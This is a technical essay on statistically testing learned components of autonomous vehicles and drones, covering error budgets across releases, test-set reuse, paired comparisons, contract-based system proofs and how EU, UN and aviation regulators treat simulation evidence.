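A developer who wants the best of twenty candidates can compare them on as many development runs as she likes, freeze the winner and test it once on fresh runs. That test needs 459 clean runs to show with 99% confidence that the component meets its contract at least 99% of the time. She could instead test all twenty and keep any that pass, but each candidate would then need 757 clean runs because it gets only a twentieth of the permitted error. Zhang and colleagues also describe testing the candidates in an order fixed beforehand, each at the full error level, and stopping at the first failure. This is valid because a bad candidate can be accepted only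 if the first bad one in the order passes.

Retuning a component on the runs that exposed its failures turns those runs into training data. Suppose a version fails in nine of 459 runs, the developer adds those nine situations to the training set, and the new version passes the same 459 runs. If the change fixed only those nine situations, the failure rate is still about 2%, and a fresh set of 459 runs would almost certainly include failures. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which a version behaves correctly on every stored test case and wrongly on everything else.

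A network retrained on new data is a new component and needs its own test, even if its training didn't use the test runs. If it fails and the developer tries again, the next version needs another test.

### An error budget for a stream of releases

Fresh runs alone aren't enough, because each new version is another chance for a bad one to pass. As with repeated looks at one test, the engineer can divide the permitted error δ so that version k gets

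δₖ = 6δ/(π²k²)

*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) proves that with such shares and new samples for every candidate, the probability of ever accepting a bad candidate is at most δ. This bound holds however the developer chooses each candidate. For a 99% requirement and a total error of 1%, the numbers of clean runs are as follows.

| Version | Share of the permitted error | Clean runs needed |
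|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61% | 508 |
| 2 | 0.15% | 646 |
| 10 | 0.006% | 966 |
| 100 | 0.00006% | 1,425 |

Even the hundredth version needs less than four hours of simulated driving, but good versions may never pass, because the test gets harder each time. If every version fails in 0.58% of runs, which is within the limit, the chance that any of them passes is less than a third, however many the developer submits. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* therefore lets the number of allowed failures grow with k. To give the tenth version a 90% chance of passing at that failure rate, the engineer needs a test that allows up to 80 failures in about 12,000 runs, roughly twice as many runs as a single test.

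She can reuse some of the error budget. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that passes a version's share of the error on to later versions once that version is approved. This works because approving a good version is not an error, so its share was not used, and if the version was bad, the error has already happened. If she expects every version to pass, she could test each one at the full 1% level, but the first failure would use up the whole budget.

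Sun and colleagues measured what happens without such controls in AI agents that analyse data and make decisions, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. A language model proposed one change to the agent in each of ten rounds, and the agent's rate of false approvals was supposed to stay below 5%. In the drug example, agents deployed without any check reached 9.8%. When every change was checked against the same stored cases, versions above 5% passed in four of 20 repetitions. With new simulated data for every change and an error budget like the one above, no version above 5% passed, and the highest rate was 4.5%. These agents still achieved 82% of the statistical power of an ideal procedure based on perfect knowledge of which changes were safe.

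The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing data. The harmful changes that passed the stored cases caused errors in kinds of studies missing from those cases, so part of the difference comes from coverage. In a second example, about launching features in a shopping app, the stored cases covered all the harmful changes, and none passed the fixed benchmark. The experiment also included no method that used fresh data without an error budget, so the evidence for the budget's benefit is mathematical, not experimental.

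### Reusing a sealed test set

Fresh runs are harder to get when the test uses labelled recordings from real cars. The engineer may then want to withhold one set of recordings from the developer and reuse it to test several versions. How many recordings she needs depends on what the developer learns from each test.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculate this in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* by counting the versions a developer could submit. If the developer learns only whether each version passed or failed, and uses those results to guide the next version, twenty tests have at most 2²⁰ possible histories, about a million. Dividing the permitted error among all of them covers whichever versions the developer submits. If the developer retires the test set as soon as a version passes, testing continues only after an unbroken series of failures,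 so the permitted error can be divided by 20 instead. The table applies this to twenty versions of the distance estimator, assuming that each recording counts as one independent trial.

| What the developer learns after each test | Clean trials needed for 99% with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 757 |
| Pass or fail, and the set is retired after the first pass | 757 |
| Pass or fail, and the set stays in use | 1,838 |
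| The number of the first failing recording, but not its contents | About 20,000 |

The last row follows from a more general result by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything an analyst has learned from a data set fits into k bits, the probability of error is at most 2ᵏ times as high as with fresh data. A developer who watches the failing recording itself learns far too many bits for this bound to help, and the set becomes development data.

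Dwork and colleagues also designed a method, Thresholdout, that compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the sealed set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the sealed-set score with noise added. The analyst can then use the sealed set to answer a huge number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. However, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer more than about n² questions from n samples if an adversary who knows the true distribution chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Feng and colleagues add that the existing methods need extremely large data sets before their guarantees apply.

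Simulation avoids most of this. The engineer can show the developer every failing run, because she can draw new ones for the next test.

### When the test changes too

New runs protect against tuning the network to old runs, but not against tuning the scenario program, the simulator or the contract. Suppose the estimator fails in 1.34% of runs when 30% of them are at night. After the failed test, the engineer decides that 20% is more realistic. The day and night failure rates stay the same, but the overall rate falls to 0.96%, which is within the estimator's limit. New runs will confirm the 0.96%, because that is the correct rate for the new program.

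A revision made after a failed test may still be right, but people look for mistakes in a test mostly after it has gone badly. If an engineer inspects only failing runs for simulator faults, every fault she finds removes a failure from the results, while faults that produced false passes stay in. She should inspect a random sample of passing runs just as closely. Changes to the distribution need a reason that doesn't depend on the test result, such as traffic records, preferably given by someone who hasn't seen the result.

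She should also run the previous version of the network under the revised test, so that an assessor can separate improvements in the network from changes in the test. Totals can hide such changes. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the results of learned models case by case after two revisions of the test software and found changes that overall accuracy had not shown, including 43 cases with worse outcomes that a simpler check had missed.

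Loosening the contract after a failure raises a similar problem. Suppose the largest error in 459 runs is 2.4 metres, and the engineer replaces the 2-metre limit with that figure. Wilks' formula supports the looser limit if she had planned to report the largest error whatever it was. But the braking code's 3-metre margin then leaves only 0.6 metres for the distance the car travels between frames, so the safety argument holds up to 12 metres per second instead of 20.

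Adding exceptions to fit the observed failures is worse, because an engineer could make any network pass this way. If five runs fail, she could exclude one kind of trailer, one angle of the sun and so on until all the remaining runs pass. A contract with new exceptions needs fresh runs, and the car has to apply the same exceptions, so that another part of the system handles those situations. Lowering the required probability from 99% to 98% needs an argument that 98% is safe enough, and the failed test does not provide one.

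### Showing that a new version is no worse

To compare two versions, the engineer can run both in the same situations with the same random draws for the weather, other drivers and sensor noise. This technique is called common random numbers. As *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) explains, the aim is to attribute differences in the results to the systems rather than to chance in the conditions. The two results in a pair are correlated, but the difference within each pair is independent of the differences within other pairs, so the usual statistics apply to these differences.

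Suppose the old version fails in 5% of foggy runs, and the engineer wants to show with 99% confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most one percentage point higher. Suppose also that the new version fails in 0.2% of situations where the old one passes, and passes in equally many where the old one fails. If she tests the versions on separate random runs, she needs about 12,400 runs of each for a 90% chance of showing this. If she instead runs both versions in each situation, she only has to count the pairs in which the new version fails and the old one passes. If this happens in at most 1% of situations, the failure rate can't have risen by more than one point. About 1,160 pairs are enough to show this if at most four of them are such cases.

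The saving largely disappears when the old version almost never fails. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused old results to certify image classifiers that had been compressed after training. If the old network is right with probability at least p, and the two networks disagree with probability at most ζ, the new one is right with probability at least p − ζ. The permitted probabilities of error for the two bounds add up. Reusing results made certification up to 4.1 times as fast, but they note no benefit when p is already close to 1. For example, if the old version has a lower bound of 99.9%, the engineer needs 510 pairs without a disagreement to conclude with 98% confidence that the new one reaches 99%. Testing the new version directly takes 459 runs without a failure and gives 99% confidence.

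Finding no significant deterioration is also not enough to show that a new version is "no worse". Small tests rarely detect deterioration, so a rule that releases a version unless the test detects harm is easiest to pass with poor data. Zhang and colleagues simulated a version that was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 categories. That rule released it in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance in every category released it in 2.6%. Under the second rule, each category's test could use the full 5% error level, because a bad version is released only if it passes the test in a category where it is bad. The engineer would have to divide the 5% among categories only if she wanted to act on some of them separately, for example by approving the estimator for daytime alone.

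Small tolerances add up over many releases. If each release may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, an estimator that starts with a 0.58% failure rate could exceed the 1% limit after five releases. Comparing every version with the same reference avoids this.

Pairing works best if the simulator is repeatable. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA gave significantly different results in repeated tests with identical starting conditions. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases gave inconsistent verdicts. Such variation could easily exceed the 0.2% of new mistakes in the fog example. The engineer can measure it by pairing the old version with itself. If the variation is independent between runs, its only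 effect is that she needs more pairs. Discarding the inconsistent cases would be a mistake, since they are probably the ones closest to failure.

On real robots, nobody can repeat a situation exactly, and trials are expensive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that compares two control policies within a fixed maximum number of trials. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

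### What lapses when another part changes

According to Vin and colleagues, an advantage of contracts is that only the changed parts need retesting. Skipping the other parts is safe if they have proofs that cover every possible input. But a statistical result covers only a distribution of inputs, and a change elsewhere in the system can shift that distribution.

| Change | Results that lapse | Results that remain |
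|---|---|---|
| Retrained distance network | Its satisfaction probability, and closed-loop tests of other learned components | The proof about the braking code |
| New braking code | Its proof, and the network's closed-loop test | The network's error rate on fixed pictures |
| New mix of situations | The overall satisfaction probability | Rates within each category, if conditions there are unchanged |
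| New camera or simulator | All tests that used its pictures | The proof about the braking code |

Improving one component can also make a later one worse. Suppose a second network finds the vehicle ahead and crops the image around it before passing it to the distance network. If the developer retrains the second network to crop more tightly, the distance network may estimate every vehicle to be closer or farther away than before, because it was trained on looser crops. Retraining the distance network on the new crops may not help. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes cases in which a more accurate earlier model made the later one worse even after the later one was retrained, because the new inputs were harder for it to separate or required more training data than it had.

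### Records that expose hidden retests

An assessor who sees only the final 459 clean runs can't tell how many tests came before them. The developer should therefore keep records that someone else can check.

| Record | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints (hashes) of the network, scenario program, simulator, contract and monitor, with the time of freezing | Whether the developer froze all five before the first test run |
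| The random seed and its source | Whether someone else supplied the seed after the freeze, so that the developer could not try several |
| A numbered list of all test attempts, including failed and abandoned ones, with the error share of each | Whether any numbers are missing and the shares stay within the total |
| The planned number of runs and allowed failures | Whether the final test matches the plan |
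| The verdict of every run, including crashes and timeouts | Whether the runs add up to the planned number |
| The computing log | Whether the simulated hours match the reported tests |
| All changes to the scenario program, simulator and contract, with reasons and dates | Whether changes follow failed tests, and how the old version performs under the new test |
| A list of the runs that developers saw or used for training | Whether any of them appear in the final test |

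The computing log is especially useful because it's hard to falsify if another company runs the machines. If the log shows 25 hours of simulated driving in the week of a 77-minute test, the developer had time for about twenty such tests and should explain what the remaining hours were for.

Records can't reveal tests run on a computer the assessor doesn't know about. A stronger check is for the assessor to choose a new seed and repeat the final test. The developer's lucky version from the first example would pass another 200 runs less than 5% of the time. A version that fails one run in 10,000 would pass about 98% of the time.

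## Using an estimate as an assumption in a system-level proof

A test of the distance estimator measures how often its estimates are good enough, but not whether the car brakes in time. To connect the two, the engineer can prove that the car is safe in every run in which the estimator meets its contract, and then use the test to bound how often the estimator meets it. The contract is then a statistically discharged assumption, meaning that the proof depends on it but only a statistical estimate supports it.

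Suppose the proof rules out a collision in any run where three contracts hold: the estimated distance stays within 2 metres of the true distance, the code commands full braking when the estimated distance is too small, and the brakes slow the car at the required rate. A collision can occur only in a run that violates at least one of these contracts, so the probability of a collision is at most the sum of the contracts' failure probabilities.

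A complete proof would show that the car never collides under the stated assumptions. If an estimate replaces one step of the proof, the engineer can conclude only something like "with 98% confidence, at least 98.5% of runs from this distribution end without a collision". Unlike the proof, that percentage applies only to the given distribution.

Since foggy runs count as passes for the estimator, another contract has to guarantee that the car is safe in fog, or the system-level contract has to exclude fog.

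### Three kinds of evidence

Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver to do this bookkeeping. They treat all evidence as the output of a "verification procedure" V, which takes a distribution of runs T and a confidence level c and returns a lower bound p on the satisfaction probability. The procedure is sound for a contract C if

P(V(T, c) ≤ P(T ⊨ C)) ≥ c

where P(T ⊨ C) is the true satisfaction probability for runs drawn from T. This is the definition of a sound statistical method, extended to every kind of evidence.

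Evidence can come from tests, proofs or outside assumptions. For a test, the tool simulates a fixed number of independent runs, counts the passes and computes the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. For a proof, the user supplies one written in the proof assistant Lean 4. If Lean accepts it, p is 1 for every distribution and confidence level; otherwise, p is 0. The tool can translate only component code that has no loops and uses only arithmetic and a few functions such as minimum and maximum.

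For an outside assumption, the user enters p and c, perhaps from a manufacturer's specification. The theory assumes that a sound procedure produced these numbers.

### Rules for combining evidence

Refinement replaces a contract with a weaker one. For example, an estimator that stays within 1 metre of the true distance also stays within 2 metres, so the weaker contract holds with the same p and c. In the last step of the argument, the engineer uses refinement to prove that the components' contracts together imply the system-level contract.

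Composition combines contracts on different components. If one holds with probability at least p₁ at confidence c₁, and the other with probability at least p₂ at confidence c₂, then both hold in the same run with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂

For example, 459 clean runs give the distance estimator a bound of 0.99 at 99% confidence. Suppose the brake supplier's tests give a bound of 0.995, also at 99% confidence, and the engineer has proved the contract of the braking code. The system-level bound is 0.99 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.985, and its confidence level is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%.

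If she wants 99% safety at 99% confidence for the whole system, she could require a bound of 99.5% at 99.5% confidence for each of the two uncertain contracts. The estimator then needs 1,058 clean runs instead of 459.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the contracts fail in different runs, so it holds however the components' failures are related. But it counts every violation as a collision, although a 3-metre overestimate may be harmless if the car is moving slowly. Testing the whole system directly can give a tighter bound from the same number of runs. The main benefit of composition is that less needs to be retested after a change.

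A further rule, weak merge, can reduce the amount of testing. It combines two contracts that cover different conditions for the same component. If the first has an assumption A₁ that holds in a known share P(A₁) of runs, the merged contract holds with probability at least

p₁P(A₁) + p₂(1 − P(A₁))

where p₁ is the bound for runs in which A₁ holds and p₂ is the bound for the rest. The merged contract guarantees only that one of the two original guarantees holds, but nothing is lost if they are the same.

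ScenicProver uses a version of this rule that doesn't require P(A₁). The user proves the first contract, and the tool draws random scenes. It counts each scene that meets A₁ as a pass and simulates only the others. If A₁ covers 35% of scenes, a test of 459 scenes needs about 300 simulations. This works for conditions that the tool can check from the starting scene, such as weather that stays the same throughout the run.

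### Emergency braking and a drone

In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind another car. The contract covers only speeds up to 5.4 metres per second, and the car starts at rest. Its distance estimate is the median of a radar, a laser and a camera reading, and must be within 0.1 metres of the true distance. All three sensors are stand-ins that add errors to the true distance, so the study contains no neural network.

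Vin and colleagues assumed that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both are accurate, the median of the three readings is too, whatever the camera reads. They proved this in Lean and did not simulate the 35% of scenes that met both conditions. They also assumed that the speedometer is exact and that the brakes work as required in 99% of runs, at 99.9% confidence.

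The second case study is a simulated drone that must stay more than 1 metre from a wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is far away. It locates itself with satellite navigation and with a camera combined with motion sensors. Both are again stand-ins. Vin and colleagues assumed that the sensors are accurate in good reception and light wind, and that the drone follows its commands closely enough when the wind is within set limits. These conditions all hold in 53% of scenes.

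The table shows the results after eight hours of simulation.

| | Braking, all scenes simulated | Braking, weak merge | Drone, all scenes simulated | Drone, weak merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated passes | 3,374 | 3,446 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound for the tested contract | 92.55% | 95.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
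| Bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence level | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

No run failed in either test of the drone comparison. The upper bound on the failure rate dropped from 0.39% to 0.19% entirely because of the 1,980 scenes that needed no simulation.

The braking comparison is harder to interpret. According to their log, Vin and colleagues produced the first column by testing only the perception contract and combining the result with the same assumed 99% for the brakes (92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%). They describe this as testing the system as a monolith, but a whole-system test would check the 5-metre distance directly. It could give a much higher bound, because an error of 0.2 metres violates the perception contract but rarely brings the cars too close.

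The two perception tests also had different failure rates, even though they used the same contract and scenario program. When every scene was simulated, 6.1% of runs failed, compared with 3.6% when the scenes covered by the proof counted as passes. With thousands of runs in each test, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The simulated sensors may have violated their assumed limits in some of the scenes that counted as passes, or the tests may have differed in a way that isn't in the logs. If the failure rates had been equal, the extra passes would have raised the bound by only about 0.2 percentage points instead of 3.

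Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Using Claude Code doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks every step. But Lean can't check whether the assumed contracts are true.

### Where the argument can fail

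The confidence level c₁c₂ is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. ScenicProver can use one simulation as evidence for several contracts, which conflicts with this assumption. Without independence, the engineer can still claim a confidence level of c₁ + c₂ − 1. For two results at 99%, the difference is tiny (98.01% against 98%), but for ten results at 95%, it is about 10 percentage points (60% against 50%).

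If she checks two contracts on the same runs, she can avoid the problem by counting the runs in which both hold. If all of 459 runs satisfy both, the joint count gives a lower bound of 99% on the probability that both hold, at 99% confidence. Combining separate bounds for the two contracts would give only 98% at 98% confidence.

A more serious mistake is to test a component on inputs that the complete system does not produce. The composition rule requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution of runs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports error rates for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The network had to identify which of five bands of the taxiway the aircraft was in. It was correct for 84% of images from the centre but only 25% of images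 from the far left. The test set had 4,084 images from the centre and 398 from the far left, so the average accuracy of 62% is a poor estimate of the network's accuracy when an aircraft has already drifted to the side.

An aircraft near the left or right edge of the runway is in the most danger. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compares a vision-based taxiing controller with one that knows the aircraft's exact position. The vision system caused extra failures mainly near those edges.

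The contract's time span must also match the proof. A bound for single frames doesn't cover a whole run, and a bound for ten-second runs doesn't cover an hour of driving, where the proof has to apply the contract 360 times. To keep the total failure probability below 1%, each ten-second stretch can have at most a 1 in 36,000 chance of failing. Each stretch after the first also starts where the previous one ended, and those states may differ from the starting states in the test.

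Outside assumptions can dominate the result without affecting the confidence level. In the braking study, the assumed 99% for the brakes limits the system-level bound to 99%, no matter how well the perception system performs. In the drone study, the assumed contracts count as certain. If they failed in 1% of the scenes they cover, up to 0.53% of all flights could be unsafe, almost three times the failure rate the final bound allows.

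Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a bridge between a guarantee about a model and the behaviour of the deployed system. If the assumption is false, the guarantee applies only to the model. ScenicProver prints a tree of all the assumptions, proofs and tests behind a result, so readers can find the assumed contracts, but the headline figure doesn't include them. In its 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly requires statistical results to keep their assumptions about inputs, model accuracy and statistics when engineers combine the results at system level. For the drone, the full claim is that if the sensors and the drone's response meet their specifications, at least 99.81% of simulated flights satisfy the contract, with 99.9% confidence.

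### Error rates in a model of the whole system

TaxiNet makes too many errors to satisfy a contract that requires every estimate to be correct. But a single wrong estimate doesn't take the aircraft off the taxiway, because the controller can steer the aircraft back at the next step. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore put the network's error rates into a model of the whole system.

They replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities, calculated from 11,108 labelled images. When the aircraft is heading straight, for example, the network classifies its heading as straight 67.5% of the time, left 30.4% and right 2.1%. At each step, the model draws an estimate from this table, the controller chooses a turn, and the aircraft moves. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees.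 In the example they report, the calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

The table is an estimate too, so they also tried to calculate confidence intervals for the system-level result. They could do this for only four steps within two hours, and even then they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. Peper and colleagues later used intervals instead of single numbers in a model of this kind.

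A less visible assumption is that the model draws a new error at every step from a distribution that depends only on the aircraft's current state. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so a real network may repeat a mistake for several seconds. A repeated error steers the aircraft steadily to one side, while independent errors to the left and right partly cancel out, so the model could underestimate the risk.

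Watson and colleagues addressed part of this problem by making separate tables for bright and dark images. TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91% accurate in bright light and 54% in the dark. The researchers calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the permitted range during two stretches of 20 steps each. The results are worst cases over all starting distributions in which the aircraft is centred and heading straight with at least 90% probability.

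| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn anew at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses one table for all the images, as in the earlier study. Its figure of 30.7% is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

They also derived a rule for longer journeys in which nobody knows the order of the conditions. Suppose that, from any starting distribution in a set φ, each stretch fails with probability at most ε, and that the distribution after a successful stretch is again in φ. Then k stretches, in any order, fail with probability at most

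1 − (1 − ε)^k

The condition on φ solves the problem of later stretches that start from untested states. For bright stretches, ε is 0.01, so the probability that at least one of ten fails is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is 0.306 and the bound rises to 97%, which is practically useless.

Watson and colleagues say that readers should be skeptical of the high error probabilities because the models are very simple. They also treat the measured error rates as exact, so their figures have no confidence levels. The separate tables account for lighting that stays the same, but errors within a stretch are still drawn independently.

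### Error bounds in a reachability proof

Geng and colleagues use statistics to bound the size of the perception error and then prove what the system can do within that bound. Since perception is often worse in some states than in others, they divide the state space into regions and give each region its own bound.

The method has four steps:

1. They record complete closed-loop runs and choose the regions using one part of the data.
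2. For each remaining run, they find the largest perception error in each region it visits.
3. They use conformal prediction to choose a bound for each region that a new run exceeds with probability at most αᵢ. The αᵢ add up to 5%, so all the bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 95%, even if errors in different regions are related.
4. A reachability tool computes every state that the system could reach if the errors stay within these bounds. A new run therefore stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 95%.

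Since each run counts as one sample, errors at neighbouring steps may be related, unlike in the taxiway models.

Geng and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that varies the error bound over time instead of by region. They simulated 4,000 runs of each of two systems and used half for testing. On the mountain car, where a network estimates position from blurred images, the best version with seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets from 5.51 to 4.36. It took 256 hours of computation, compared with 48 for the earlier method, and its bounds held in 95.2% of the test runs, compared with 94.2%.

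For a small racing car with a laser sensor, the two methods computed reachable sets with almost the same total area, 2.46 and 2.47 square metres. The new method proved that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the other method. Both took about 200 hours.

These guarantees require an exact model of the car's motion. As usual with conformal prediction, new runs must also come from the same closed-loop distribution, and the 95% is an average over calibration sets. The engineer could instead choose each region's bound with Wilks' formula, which provides a separate confidence level but requires more runs or wider bounds.

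## What regulators accept as simulation evidence

Regulators of automated cars, aircraft and medical devices accept simulation as part of the evidence for approval, usually alongside physical tests and an argument that the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further in 2008, when it accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials. However, none of the main rules in these three fields lets a manufacturer win approval with a simulated pass rate alone.

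### Automated vehicles in the European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving automated driving systems and is binding in every member state. It covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park, so it would apply to the distance estimator only as part of such a vehicle.

Manufacturers may use simulation to verify their safety concept, particularly in situations that are hard to reproduce on a track or a road. They may not use it to replace the regulation's physical tests, however many simulated runs pass. In one of these tests, the vehicle has to follow another that brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared or more.

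Some of the requirements already have the form of a contract. If another vehicle cuts in while travelling 60 kilometres per hour slower, an automated car with belted passengers must avoid a collision whenever more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact. This applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The regulation sets no satisfaction probability for this requirement, so a 99% bound would not show compliance.

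The rules for overall safety require manufacturers to show that their system doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. The footnote gives no confidence level, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

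The distance estimator's 99% success rate over ten-second runs allows 3.6 violations per hour on average. Deaths would stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour only if fewer than one in 36 million of those violations were fatal. The engineer would need evidence about the rest of the car to show this.

### The European credibility assessment

A manufacturer that relies on simulation must also show that its simulation tools are credible. The regulation covers five factors: how the manufacturer manages the models, the team's expertise, the description of the simulation and its assumptions, the origin of the data, and technical checks of the models. These checks include comparing simulated results with physical ones. The outcome defines the conditions under which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence.

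The European Commission sets no general limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses a threshold and justifies it for the purpose of the test. The manufacturer must also trace how uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary. It must give a distribution or a confidence interval for critical parameters that it can't determine exactly. The allowance of 0.02 for the distance estimator's simulation gap is one way to express a safety margin.

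For models with random elements, the manufacturer must describe the variance and be able to repeat a run exactly. Researchers found that the CARLA simulator gave different results from identical settings, which would make the second condition hard to meet. The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook" and stores every version of the simulator that produced evidence. The authority assesses these documents and may run its own physical tests.

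Most of these requirements apply whether or not the software contains a neural network. If the system uses algorithms that keep learning, the manufacturer must document how they process data. The regulation sets no pass rate for a network whose training has ended.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the credibility assessment unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type used this way. Cars in this mode may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid all collisions with obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

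### The new United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

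Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to the US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of that regulation, and may conclude that it can't adopt it.

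Both texts depend mainly on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), the drafts give more weight to safety cases, safety management and monitoring in service than to strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

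The paragraphs of Regulation 185 quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* require the manufacturer to explain how it selects scenarios and which metrics and targets it uses to judge whether they cover the operating conditions. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Real-world tests are one of the regulation's three sources of evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence", but none of the paragraphs it quotes contains this rule.

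Coverage and satisfaction probability measure different things. A condition that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 63% chance of being absent from 459 random runs, so those runs can support the 99% claim without covering that condition. One run in each of 100 cells covers them all, but a cell with a 40% failure rate would still pass its single run 60% of the time. The engineer needs random runs to estimate the probability and selected runs to achieve coverage, and should report the two results separately.

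Draft guidance from May 2026 explains how simulators are assessed but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A European Commission proposal in the same collection would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, within the simulator's demonstrated scope. The United Nations rules on driver assistance contain a similar annex, so credibility assessment is not limited to driverless cars.

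Regulators are still discussing how to treat learned components. Working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include an October 2026 proposal from Japan on "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Japan lists problems with reproducing these systems' behaviour and finding the causes of accidents. Such a system may not produce a distance estimate, so the engineer would have to write the contract about the car's movement instead. The Netherlands proposes to regulate how companies manage data, training and changes to their models, which would avoid separate test procedures for AI products. A UN group plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

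In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### Aviation

In their guidance for large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) interpret the limit on catastrophic failures as about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't practically show a rate that low, since 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

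Neither authority normally applies that number to software errors. Under the industry standard DO-178C, the required rigour of development and verification depends on how serious a failure would be. According to its predecessor, DO-178B, there is no numerical target because the available methods for estimating the probability of remaining errors did not give results that were trustworthy enough.

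This approach is difficult to apply to neural networks because developers can't trace each learned weight to a written requirement. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning therefore proposes "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. Applicants define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide a quantified limit on how much worse the model might do on new data. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It is guidance and sets no single pass rate or confidence level for all applications.

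EASA began turning this work into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a non-binding proposal published for consultation in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is also not binding. The FAA wants to work within existing safety requirements, start with lower-risk uses, and distinguish systems that stop learning before service from those that keep learning in service.

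The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. Manufacturers could use it to show compliance if the authorities recognise it, but they would still have to meet the safety requirements for the whole aircraft.

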